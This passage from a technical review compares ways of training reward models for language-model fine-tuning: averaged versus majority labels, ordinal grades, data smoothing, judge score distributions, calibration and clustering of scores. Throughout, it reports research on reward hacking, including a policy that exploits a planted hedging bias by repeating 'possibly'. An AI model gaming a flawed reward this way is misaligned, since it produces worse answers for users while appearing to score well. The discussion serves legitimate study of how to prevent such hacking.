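The experiments in the body of the paper don't include policy training either. The closest test uses 500 role-playing prompts with 5 to 10 answers each, and the reward model picks the answer it scores highest. After training on a mixture of role-play and general data, the probabilistic model picked an answer that annotators had labelled good 54.1% of the time, against 51.2% for the Bradley-Terry model and 53.4% for Bradley-Terry with a margin. Choosing among at most ten answers puts little optimisation pressure on a reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score began to fall only after the policy had drifted much further.

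## The case for fitting the average judgement

Defenders of averaging argue that it preserves how closely annotators were split. If six of ten annotators prefer the short answer about the wine stain and four prefer the long one, a majority label records only that the short answer won, while the average also records the margin. Fitting the average with log-loss gives a predicted probability of 0.6 for the short answer. Across many comparisons, the predictions should then be calibrated, meaning that among pairs where the reward model predicts 60%, the first answer wins about 60% of the time. A calibrated reward model gives an ambiguous pair a small score gap, so the policy gains little by exploiting that gap.

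Suppose the policy starts at even odds between two answers and the KL penalty's coefficient, beta, is 1. At a reward gap of 0.41, which matches a six-to-four vote among annotators, the best policy's net gain after the penalty is about 0.02. If hard labels (targets of exactly 0 or 1) had pushed the gap to 3, the net gain would be about 0.86, roughly forty times as much for the same mild preference. A smaller beta narrows that ratio, so the protection that fitting the average judgement gives depends partly on how heavily the developer penalises movement away from the starting policy.

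All this assumes that the trainer can estimate the average in the first place, and most comparisons come with a single verdict.

### Grades as estimates of a vote share

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that graded verdicts make the average easier to estimate. Their target is the share of the whole population that would prefer the first answer. They treat an annotator as a random draw from that population and turn her grade into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "the same". They make one assumption, which they call marginal unbiasedness:

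$$\mathbb{E}[Z\mid x,y_1,y_2]=P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x).$$

Any one annotator's grade can be far off, as long as the grades average out to the true share. Liu and colleagues call this the "wisdom of the crowd", after Galton's 1907 article on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

Training on ordinary binary verdicts already relies on this assumption. If 80% of people prefer A, and a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the votes of randomly chosen annotators average 0.8 in expectation. If annotators can also choose a tie, which counts as 0.5, then 60% choosing "A is better" and 40% choosing "the same" also gives an average of 0.8. Log-loss is linear in the label, so the expected loss depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, every unbiased scale would therefore lead to the same reward model.

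With limited data, a finer scale helps because each label lies closer to the true share. When the share is 0.8, a binary vote has a variance of 0.16. A tie option can lower it to 0.06, and five grades in steps of 0.25 can lower it to 0.01. Flipping a coin weighted by the grade turns a graded label into a binary one, so a binary label amounts to a graded label plus extra noise. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that finer grades never raise the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random signs. A lower value gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The theorem doesn't quantify the benefit.

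The theorem also compares two ways to fit the average judgement, using either grades or single votes. Its binary label is the vote of one random annotator, which is an unbiased estimate of the share. A majority label is 1 whenever the share exceeds a half, so it is biased and the theorem does not cover it. A majority label is also free of sampling noise if the panel is large enough. The proof therefore favours grades over single votes, but does not show whether either is better than majority labels.

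For the experiments, a reward model with 27 billion parameters stood in for the population. Liu and colleagues converted its score gaps into probabilities, drew labels from those probabilities on different scales, and trained two small reward models five times on each kind of label. The results on RewardBench were:

| Training label | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
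| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| One binary vote | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, all differences were below one percentage point. The labels were unbiased by construction, and none of the four was a majority verdict.

A second experiment bears more closely on hacking. Liu and colleagues fixed the training set at 32,768 comparisons and varied the proportion of ties. Without ties, the Gemma model's log-loss against the large model's probabilities was 6.48. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would have a loss of 0.69, and on an evenly split pair a loss of 6.5 corresponds to a score gap of about 13. When a quarter of the comparisons were ties, the loss fell to 0.60. Accuracy on held-out comparisons moved only from 93.6% to 94.7%. The Llama model's loss fell from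 1.04 to 0.33. Ties kept the gaps down, and accuracy barely registered it. This is a good reason to be uneasy about the HelpSteer filter, which leaves near-zero pairs out of training. (Training on nothing but ties failed, as one would expect, because a constant score fits them perfectly.)

Human annotators may not be unbiased in this sense. Suppose the ten people who judged the wine stain answers are the whole population. Six of them prefer A, so the true share is 0.6. Their six "slightly better" grades count 0.75 each and the four emphatic verdicts for B count 0, so the average grade is 0.45 and the fit ranks B first. The theorem assumes that a grade expresses how many people would agree, but these annotators used it to express how much the difference mattered to them.

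Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. That would give the number a definite meaning, which the hand-picked soft labels lack. But annotators, who are hired for their own opinions, would also have to guess other people's. The experiments used no human annotators, so they don't show how well people can do this.

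### One verdict on an unusual answer

Averaging works best when there are many verdicts, but a policy may find exploits among answers that annotators rarely saw. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace reward hacking to such answers, using an example of three options with true values of 1, 0 and 0. The first could be a plain answer about the wine stain, the second a vague one, and the third advice in rhyming couplets. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the plain answer beats either of the others with probability 0.73. Annotators compare it with the vague answer a thousand times and with the couplets once.

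The thousand verdicts put the first gap close to its true value of 1. The single verdict on the couplets can't pin down their gap, because log-loss keeps falling as the gap grows in favour of whichever answer won. The couplets have a 0.27 probability of winning. If they win, their score rises without limit, and a policy that maximises the score will write couplets. If they lose, the order is right but the gap is still far too large. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is some three-option problem in which plain log-loss leads the policy to a worthless option with probability at least 9%. The fitted scores do converge to the true ones if the dataset grows while the mix of comparisons stays the same.

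Many developers already limit the damage by training the reward model for only one pass over the data. Zhu and colleagues show that this helps because, after one gradient step from equal scores, each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the plain answer would have a net count of about +463, the vague answer about −462, and the couplets +1 or −1. The couplets therefore can't overtake the plain answer. They still score far above the vague answer, even though the two are equally poor, because the scores partly reflect how often annotators saw an answer.

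Iterative Data Smoothing keeps training and changes the labels as it goes. In each round the trainer first updates the reward model on the current labels, which start at 0 or 1. She then moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction, with a smoothing rate $s$:

$$y_{\text{new}}=(1-s)\,y_{\text{old}}+s\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

A single verdict on the couplets barely changes their score in the first round, so the prediction stays near 0.5. With $s$ at 0.7, the value used in the language-model tests, a label of 1 falls to 0.65, then to about 0.55, then to 0.51, and soon it barely pushes the score up. For the plain and vague answers, the model learns to predict 0.73 early on. A label of 1 then becomes 0.81 and a label of 0 becomes 0.51, but since 73% of the original labels are 1, the average is still 0.73. Smoothing therefore preserves the average if the model has had enough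 data to learn it, but otherwise erases the verdict.

The paper's formal analysis looks less favourable. In its equations, the model ends up indifferent on every pair if training goes on long enough, so the trainer has to stop while its predictions for the common pairs are near the true shares. But the equations don't quite match the printed algorithm. They move a dissenting verdict's label towards the reverse of the model's prediction, whereas the algorithm moves it towards the prediction itself. Under the algorithm, a reward gap can settle wherever the labels and the prediction agree.

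Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated problems with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons, using one random seed. The policy trained on smoothed labels reached the best option as the KL limit loosened, while the one trained with plain log-loss got worse.

They then tested language models, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used it to relabel Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. The models trained on hard labels started to overfit after one or two passes through the data. For each method, they picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and trained a policy against it. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with hard labels but kept rising with smoothed labels.

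This comes close to the ideal experiment, because it changes the labels, holds the comparisons fixed and then measures hacking. But the soft labels come from the reward model's own predictions rather than from disagreement among annotators. With enough data, plain log-loss on single votes would also fit the average judgement. The test is therefore evidence that curbing overfitting on sparse data reduces hacking, at least for a policy with 125 million parameters, which was very small even by 2024 standards. Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to random variation in the labels and accept that bias may contribute. Smoothing doesn't protect against a bias that most annotators share, such as a taste for confident answers, because the model has plenty of data from which to learn it.

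### When the gaps may be too small

A small gap is an advantage only if the reward model might be wrong about the pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that soft labels can limit how much a policy improves. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and treats beta times the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$ as the score of an answer. A variant called conservative DPO uses soft labels, so a pair with a label of 0.7 stops pushing the policy to widen the gap between the two scores once it reaches 0.85.

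The paper proposes multiplying the gap by a factor that depends on the soft label $p$:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\Delta\big).$$

An even split gets a factor of zero and so has no influence, while a label of 0.7 gets a factor of 0.4. The method's name refers to an average of the two answers' probabilities, but the method doesn't fit the average judgement, because for any label above a half, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. At a gap of zero, the two methods have gradients of the same size, $p-0.5$. At larger gaps, the soft-label loss starts to rise as the gap grows, while the new loss continues to fall.

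They also treat ties differently. The paper criticises conservative DPO for making "unnecessary model updates" on evenly split pairs, which force the two answers into balance. A defender of averaging would say these updates are the method's purpose, because they discourage oversensitivity.

To show the drawback of soft labels, the researchers simulated a choice among 100 actions with a linear true reward. The training data clustered around two actions, one of them in a low-reward region. After training on 500,000 samples, the policy based on soft labels closely reproduced the data, and its most likely action was in the low-reward cluster. Hard labels and the new loss both moved probability to actions with a higher reward. The paper also reports that the new loss produced better answers than conservative DPO on language tasks where another language model supplied the labels and most labels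 were only modestly confident.

Widening the gaps between scores works well in the simulation because the preference labels follow the true reward, so there is no systematic error to exploit and wider gaps do no harm. A developer who trusted the scores that much could get a similar effect from an averaging fit by lowering beta. Still, the simulation shows that averaging can reduce quality somewhat when the reward is right, and that its defenders can't assume every small gap is an improvement.

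### The mean and the mode in language-model judges

The most extensive direct comparisons of means and modes come from studies of language models that act as judges. Such a judge assigns a probability to each possible score, like the distributional reward model that scored answers from 1 to 9. Developers usually use the most probable score (the mode), but they can use the mean instead.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of a language model judge's score distribution with its mode, the most likely score. They tested four judges from 2024, prompted in several ways, on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of answers with human preferences. The mean agreed with the human choice more often than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored each RewardBench answer separately and without an explanation, using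 the mean raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's modes were equal on 17% of the pairs, and Llama's on 35%. A tie counts as half correct, whereas the mean was higher for the right answer on 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's. This accounts for about 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4.0 points and 6.7 of Llama's 7.1. Where the modes differed, switching to the mean made little net difference. Even on a finer scale with 99 possible scores, GPT-4o's modes tied on 20% of pairs.

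The MT-Bench accuracy figures leave out every pair on which the human judges disagreed, so they don't measure how well a model matches split votes. But Wang, Zhang and Choi also measured squared error against the average human vote on all pairs, including the contested ones. Using the mean instead of the mode cut this error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a mode can only register a win, a loss or a tie, and none of these is close to an average vote of 70%.

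They also found that asking a judge to reason before scoring narrows its distribution of scores, probably because the judge commits to one line of argument and scores to match. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. When the researchers took the mean of judges' scores, leaving out the reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. When judges scored each answer separately on RewardBench, leaving it out raised their average accuracy by 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. Smaller judges did need to reason when they had to name the better of two answers outright. Without reasoning, one of them, Prometheus 2, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

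Expected scores also make judges more consistent. A judge may give one answer the higher score and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had judges score on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, and took the expected score. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, these contradictions fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. The researchers also reduced circular preferences and similar contradictions from 15.2% to 4.4% by adding up the judge's preference probabilities over both orders of presentation, or by breaking ties according to how predictable the text was to the judge. Accuracy held steady or improved, although consistency alone does not make a judge accurate.

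Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found, in *JudgeMoE*, that mean scores tracked human scores better than the most probable score in most of their runs. They then combined six small judges by pooling their full distributions before computing a score. The pool's rank correlation with human scores was 0.383 when the weights depended on the answer and 0.304 when the weights were equal. The best single judge reached 0.341. The researchers regard the difference between this judge and the answer-weighted pool as inconclusive on their original ten test conditions, although it became statistically significant when they added six more.

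The most useful result for this debate is that the judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.78. Averaging six scores with independent errors of equal size would remove 83% of the error variance, but at a correlation of 0.78 it removes only about 19%. The average guess in the ox competition was accurate because some people guessed too high and others too low. If annotators share a bias toward long or confident answers, the average will have the same bias, and a policy can exploit it on almost every prompt.

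All three papers measure how well a score agrees with human judgements, or with the judge's other verdicts, on existing answers. They don't show how well a mean or a mode would resist hacking by a policy trained to raise it.

### An average that nobody holds

The best-known complaint about averages is that they can match no one's opinion. If 55% of annotators give answer A a 4 and 45% give it a 1, the average is 2.65, and a panel that found the answer middling could have produced nearly the same figure. The problem is milder with comparisons, because a prediction of 0.6 accurately describes a panel in which 60% prefer one answer, even if every member is certain.

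Defenders can reply that the reward doesn't have to describe any annotator, because the policy often has to answer a user whose tastes are unknown. If users resemble annotators, the expected rating for A is 2.65, so answer B, which everyone rates 3, is the better choice. I think this reply is correct but incomplete. It treats ratings as quantities that can be added up, so that a drop from 4 to 1 is exactly three times as bad as a drop from 4 to 3. It also accepts a worse answer for users who would have liked A, even where the prompt offers a clue to who they are, and a single average can't represent hidden groups of annotators.

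Fitting the average judgement does not by itself reward compromises that please no one. In the earlier example, joking answers averaged 3.4 and plain ones 3.8, but a half-joking answer that annotators rated gets a high score only if they liked it. If they never rated one, the network may interpolate and give it about 3.6, even if everyone would have hated it. A mode-seeking reward model can make the same mistake by interpolating between its scores of 5 and 4, so the problem is extrapolating from sparse data, whichever fit the trainer uses.

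### Calibration after the policy changes

A more serious objection is that a reward model is calibrated only relative to a particular set of answers. Even if its 60% predictions come true 60% of the time on the training data, they may not on the answers the policy writes later. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by favouring answers that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake.

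Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration during a training run. Both work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge they tested, a model with 26 billion parameters that estimates the probability that the final answer to a maths problem is correct. They asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then adjusted the probability $p$ with two constants:

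$$r=\sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\big).$$

The fit used 1,024 labelled answers from other language models. The constants then stayed fixed while the 1.7-billion-parameter policy model trained against $r$.

After 100 steps, the policy's accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key as the reward gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. On 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the reward's expected calibration error (the average distance between predicted and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar predictions) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same base model. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of hacking.

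That is encouraging for calibrated rewards, but it doesn't show that calibration prevented hacking. The ordinary judge also undervalued its policy's answers, by 0.09 to 0.13, and that policy reached 75.5%. Agnihotri and Kapoor treat the difference between the two policies as unresolved because each was trained only once. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's mean, so understating every score by the same amount has no effect. Also, 100 steps may be too few for hacking to appear, since true quality in the medical run in *Rubric Dropout* didn't peak until around step 240.

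The calibration failed when the problems became harder. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly got wrong. On that policy's answers, the average predicted probability of being correct was 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The two constants came from answers of mixed difficulty and didn't suit a set of mostly wrong answers. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for sound steps, so correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, where an answer key would have given 1 and 0. The policy improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

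Even so, the researchers saw no hacking. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout. A policy that had learned to fool the judge would have raised that share, so the overconfidence seems to have come from the harder problems.

One proposal is to recalibrate on about a hundred labelled answers of the new kind. In a separate test on programming problems, this cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. For maths and code, an answer key or a test suite can supply the labels cheaply. A reward model for tact or clarity would need several annotators to judge each of the policy's new answers, and the developer would need fresh judgements whenever the policy's writing changed enough to make the old calibration doubtful.

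## The case for committing to one judgement

When annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, some may have skimmed the longer answer, misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. A developer who thinks most disagreement arises from such mistakes has little reason to fit a reward model to the average vote, because the average preserves the mistakes in proportion to how often people made them. She wants to know which answer is better, and the majority vote is her best estimate.

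Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite two signs that mistakes are common. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, all comparisons are equally hard and annotators err independently. An agreement rate of 72.6% then means that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of five annotators is right about 97% of the time.

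The same reasoning applies to the seven-to-three vote on the wine stain. If each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time, the odds are about 30 to 1 that A is better. An averaging fit predicts 0.7, which understates how sure the developer should be. But A may be only slightly better, since ten careful judges could all notice a trivial difference. A reward model trained on majority labels with the ordinary log-loss turns confidence about the order into a large score gap.

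Another argument is that developers should discard small differences in reward scores because they reflect spurious preferences more than real differences in quality. A reward model that can output any number will almost never give two equally good answers exactly the same score. The difference may come from annotators' habits or accidents of training, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

These arguments support three practices. Majority labelling records only the winner of a vote, so a six-to-four vote for the short answer A becomes an outright win. Label cleaning removes or reverses individual verdicts that look like mistakes. Sorting into classes gives every answer one of a few scores, such as pass or fail, so answers in the same class tie.

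Like mode-seeking, sorting discards detail, but it discards small differences in score instead of minority opinions. The two can have opposite effects on a close pair. For the six-to-four vote, majority labelling puts no upper limit on the gap between the scores, while sorting makes the gap zero if both answers pass. A developer can also sort the scores of a reward model trained to fit averages, so evidence for sorting isn't necessarily evidence for majority labels.

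### Ten reward models vote on the labels

Most preference datasets have only one verdict per pair, so there is no majority to take. To make a substitute for the majority, Wang, Zheng and their colleagues at Fudan University trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, using the same data in a different random order each time. For each pair, they averaged the ten models' score gaps in favour of the answer that the annotator had chosen, and they call this average the preference strength.

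For about a quarter of the pairs, the preference strength was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, with a strength of −5.86, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The strength was 0.003 for a pair of nearly identical questions about a user's running plans, and 9.16 for a pair in which the annotator preferred a refusal to give out a singer's home address.

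To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set, then sorted the set by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the strongest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the weakest. If GPT-4 was right, reversing every label in the weakest group would correct about five labels for each one it spoiled, while reversing those near zero would spoil about as many as it corrected.

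The researchers then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. When the researchers reversed the labels in the weakest fifth, those pairs became about as useful as normal data. They therefore flip labels that look wrong, because the pairs still contain information even though their labels are reversed.

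Ambiguous pairs have no correct ranking to restore, so the researchers recommend label smoothing, which gives the chosen answer a soft label below 1. Smoothing also helped with the tenth of the data that had the strongest preferences. A reward model trained on those pairs alone quickly fitted them while its validation loss rose, probably because it had learned superficial patterns.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, a later conference version of the work, combined these steps in one formula. If $\hat\mu$ is the preference strength of a pair, the soft label for the chosen answer is

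$$p=\sigma(\hat\mu).$$

The best-fitting score gap is therefore $\hat\mu$, the average gap across the ten models. The soft label is about 0.003 for the study advice, 0.50 for the running plans and 0.9999 for the singer's address. The new reward model learns to strongly favour the response the annotator rejected for the study advice, score the running plans about equally, and strongly favour the annotator's choice for the singer's address.

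This recipe mixes committing and averaging. It overrules an annotator's verdict that conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data, as a mode-seeking trainer would. But it fits an average over models, keeps gaps small on ambiguous pairs and gives every pair a finite target. The ten models also share a training set, so they can have the same biases. They could treat a consistent minority taste as a labelling error.

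### What happened when policies trained on the cleaned labels

The Fudan researchers trained policies without a KL penalty to expose differences between the reward models. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's distance from its starting point rose sharply and erratically late in training. Adding a margin equal to the preference strength did not prevent this. (Both papers print the margin outside the logistic function, where it would not affect training, so the formula is probably a misprint of the one in *Llama 2*.) With reward models trained on flipped or smoothed labels, the distance grew steadily.

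GPT-4 Turbo then compared the finished policies with one trained on the ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts for each test. These are the results that Wang and colleagues report for flipping and for their combined formula, with ties making up the remainder:

| Test | Flipped labels: wins–losses | Soft labels from preference strength: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 66–10 | 69–7 |
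| Helpful prompts | 20–20 | 24–16 |
| Summaries of familiar material | 53–42 | 64–28 |
| Summaries of unfamiliar material | 53–35 | 61–34 |

Cleaning the labels helped most with harmful prompts, where the researchers suspect the original data was especially noisy. Flipping labels made no net difference on helpful prompts. Flipping commits to one winner, while soft labels preserve the size of the ensemble's preference, so comparing them is a rough test of whether committing works better. Soft labels did slightly better than flipping on all four tests, so there is no sign that it does. With only 100 prompts, though, the difference is noticeable only for familiar summaries.

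The comparisons are also only indirect evidence about hacking, because they cover only the finished policies. GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured longer answers. On Arena-Hard, the soft-label policy's answers averaged 386 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), compared with 338 for the ordinary policy.

### A perfect ranking can still be oversensitive

The more recent argument for discarding fine gradations comes from Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, argue that benchmarks usually ask whether a reward model can tell a good answer from a bad one and rarely ask whether it treats equally good answers equally. They measure these abilities separately. If $u$ is an answer's true quality and $r$ its score, then

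$$\text{discriminative ability}=P\big(r(a)>r(b)\mid u(a)>u(b)\big),$$

$$\text{specificity}=P\big(r(a)=r(b)\mid u(a)=u(b)\big).$$

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. In practice, two scores count as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, and a better answer counts as correctly ranked only if it scores more than $\epsilon$ above the worse one.

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally correct answers because the tournament has several events. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. These two correct answers were 18 points apart, and Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored higher than Farah at −18.8. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1's discriminative ability across eight candidate names was 83.3%,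 but its specificity was only 25%.

Better ranking alone would not solve this. Viswanathan and colleagues prove it with a simple model in which people can distinguish only a limited number of quality levels, so $u$ is a whole number. The score is

$$r=s\,u+d+\eta,\qquad |\eta|<\frac{s}{2},$$

where $s$ is the distance between neighbouring levels, $d$ is a constant and $\eta$ is an error that depends on the answer. An answer one level higher starts $s$ points ahead. The errors in two scores can differ by less than $s$, so they can never overturn that lead, and the ranking of unequal answers is perfect. But two answers on the same level have different errors, so their scores almost never match. Discriminative ability is 100% and specificity is zero.

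A tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. If the errors are spread evenly over their range and we measure $\epsilon$ in units of $s$, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is $1-\epsilon^2/2$ and specificity is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$. A tolerance of 0.1 gives 99.5% and 19% respectively. The average of the two peaks at a tolerance of two thirds, where they are about 78% and 89%. If there are only two levels, a threshold halfway between them gives 100% for both, because every good answer scores above it and every bad answer below. But a threshold that cuts through the middle of a level separates half of the equally good pairs at that level, and puts the answers in each of those pairs a full class apart.

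The researchers also analyse errors that follow a normal distribution, which lets the scores of good and bad answers overlap. If the two levels are two standard deviations apart, the original scores rank about 92% of unequal pairs correctly and reverse the other 8%. A threshold halfway between the levels ranks only 71% correctly, but it turns 27% into ties and reverses just 2.5%. Specificity rises from zero to 73%. Losing some correct rankings can be worthwhile because a reversal trains the policy towards the worse answer, while a tie provides no training signal.

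The proof assumes that quality comes in discrete levels. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. But if one explanation is slightly clearer than another and readers would benefit from the difference, scoring them as tied is an error.

### How clustering sorts the scores

The developer has no list of quality levels for a new prompt, so Viswanathan and colleagues use the reward model's uncertainty to estimate which answers belong to the same level. Their method works on any neural reward model without retraining.

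The policy writes several answers to a prompt. The reward model scores each one four times, using dropout to switch off a random 2% of its internal values each time. If the four scores for an answer vary widely, the method treats that answer's score as uncertain.

Next comes the probability that two scores are effectively equal. The method treats each score as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that two scores lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other is

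$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

The method then groups the answers into clusters so that this probability exceeds a chosen minimum for every pair in a cluster. A chain of small differences therefore can't join two answers that are far apart. The method ranks the clusters by average score and gives them consecutive whole numbers as rewards. Every answer in a cluster receives the same reward, and the size of the gap between clusters doesn't affect the rewards.

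Developers must choose $\Delta$ and the minimum probability for each reward model. The researchers set them using 13 handwritten prompts with labelled groups of equivalent answers. For Skywork V1, they chose a $\Delta$ of 10 and a minimum probability of 0.8.

Clustering can't correct an error larger than the width of a cluster, as the Wimbledon scores show. If dropout barely changes those scores, seven of the eight names would fall into two clusters. The first would contain Djokovic, Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei, with scores from −1.3 to −8.2. The second would contain the men's doubles champions Juan Sebastián Cabal and Farah, at −15.4 and −19.3, and two wrong answers, Sock and Martina Hingis. Clustering would remove Sock's lead over Farah and the differences among the top three names, but it would still reward naming Djokovic over naming Farah because they are in different clusters.

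### Results on tied answers

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on the RewardBench 2 prompts with several correct answers. They assumed all correct answers were equally good and all wrong ones equally bad, and set the tolerance at 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. The final column gives the benchmark's own score, which combines accuracy with a check that the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among correct ones.

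| Reward model | Specificity before → after | Discriminative ability before → after | Benchmark score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 41.4 → 78.5 | 97.0 → 82.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4 → 56.0 | 93.3 → 85.4 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Clustering raised specificity for all four models, and the average of specificity and discriminative ability rose too. GRM changed most, gaining 37 points of specificity and losing 14 points of discriminative ability. The benchmark's own score fell for every model. Part of its accuracy component requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, so a model fails a prompt if even one correct answer ties with a wrong one. Whether this loss matters depends on how a policy uses the scores.

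Averaging four dropout scores without clustering them did not improve on the original scores, so the benefit of clustering doesn't come from smoothing out random variation. Splitting each batch at its median raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%, because it fails half the answers even when most are correct. Varying the number of dropout passes between 3 and 12 made almost no difference, so the chosen width of the clusters may matter more than a precise estimate of uncertainty.

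### Policies trained on a hedging bias

The researchers next built a reward model with a known flaw. They took prompts whose instructions a program can check, and sorted answers by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most training pairs, an answer that followed the instructions beat one that didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, either both answers followed the instructions or neither did, and the hedged answer won.

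Policies trained on the original scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, they exploited the hedging preference heavily. Given a riddle about something easy to get into but hard to get out of, the policy first answered that it was a casino, with a couple of qualifications, and later wrote sentences that repeated "possibly" again and again. The policy trained on clustered scores settled on a casino. Across three runs, clustering reduced hedging and preserved more of the gain in correctness. With 10% hedging pairs, the original scores still led to a decline in correctness, but the exploit was less obvious.

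This is direct evidence about hacking, because a program measured true success while the policy trained on a flawed reward. It also shows that treating scores more coarsely isn't always safer. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of the pairs were hedging pairs, but correctness collapsed when 20% were.

The experiment does not test majority labels. The hedged answer won every biased pair, so there was no minority opinion to discard. Taking the majority or averaging the labels would have preserved the bias in full. The remedy was to let equally correct answers tie.

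### Policies trained on existing reward models

In a more realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained policies against the four reward models from the benchmark. They used 60,000 prompts, half from real conversations and half from collections of maths problems and checkable instructions. They trained with two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds for each, then tested every policy on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and one instruction-following benchmark. This gave 24 comparisons between original and clustered scores.

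Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as unchanged. If clustering made no difference and the tests were independent, all ten changes would be improvements only about one time in a thousand. The tests aren't independent, because the same policy supplies the results on all three benchmarks, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

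Clustering the reward scores can limit the damage from training as well as improve ability. The starting model solved 47.2% of MATH problems. After training against GRM with the weaker KL penalty, it solved 39.5% with the original scores and 45.9% with clustered ones, so clustering prevented most of the decline. With Skywork V1 and the stronger penalty, both methods improved on the starting model, reaching 51.9% with the original scores and 52.6% with clustered ones.

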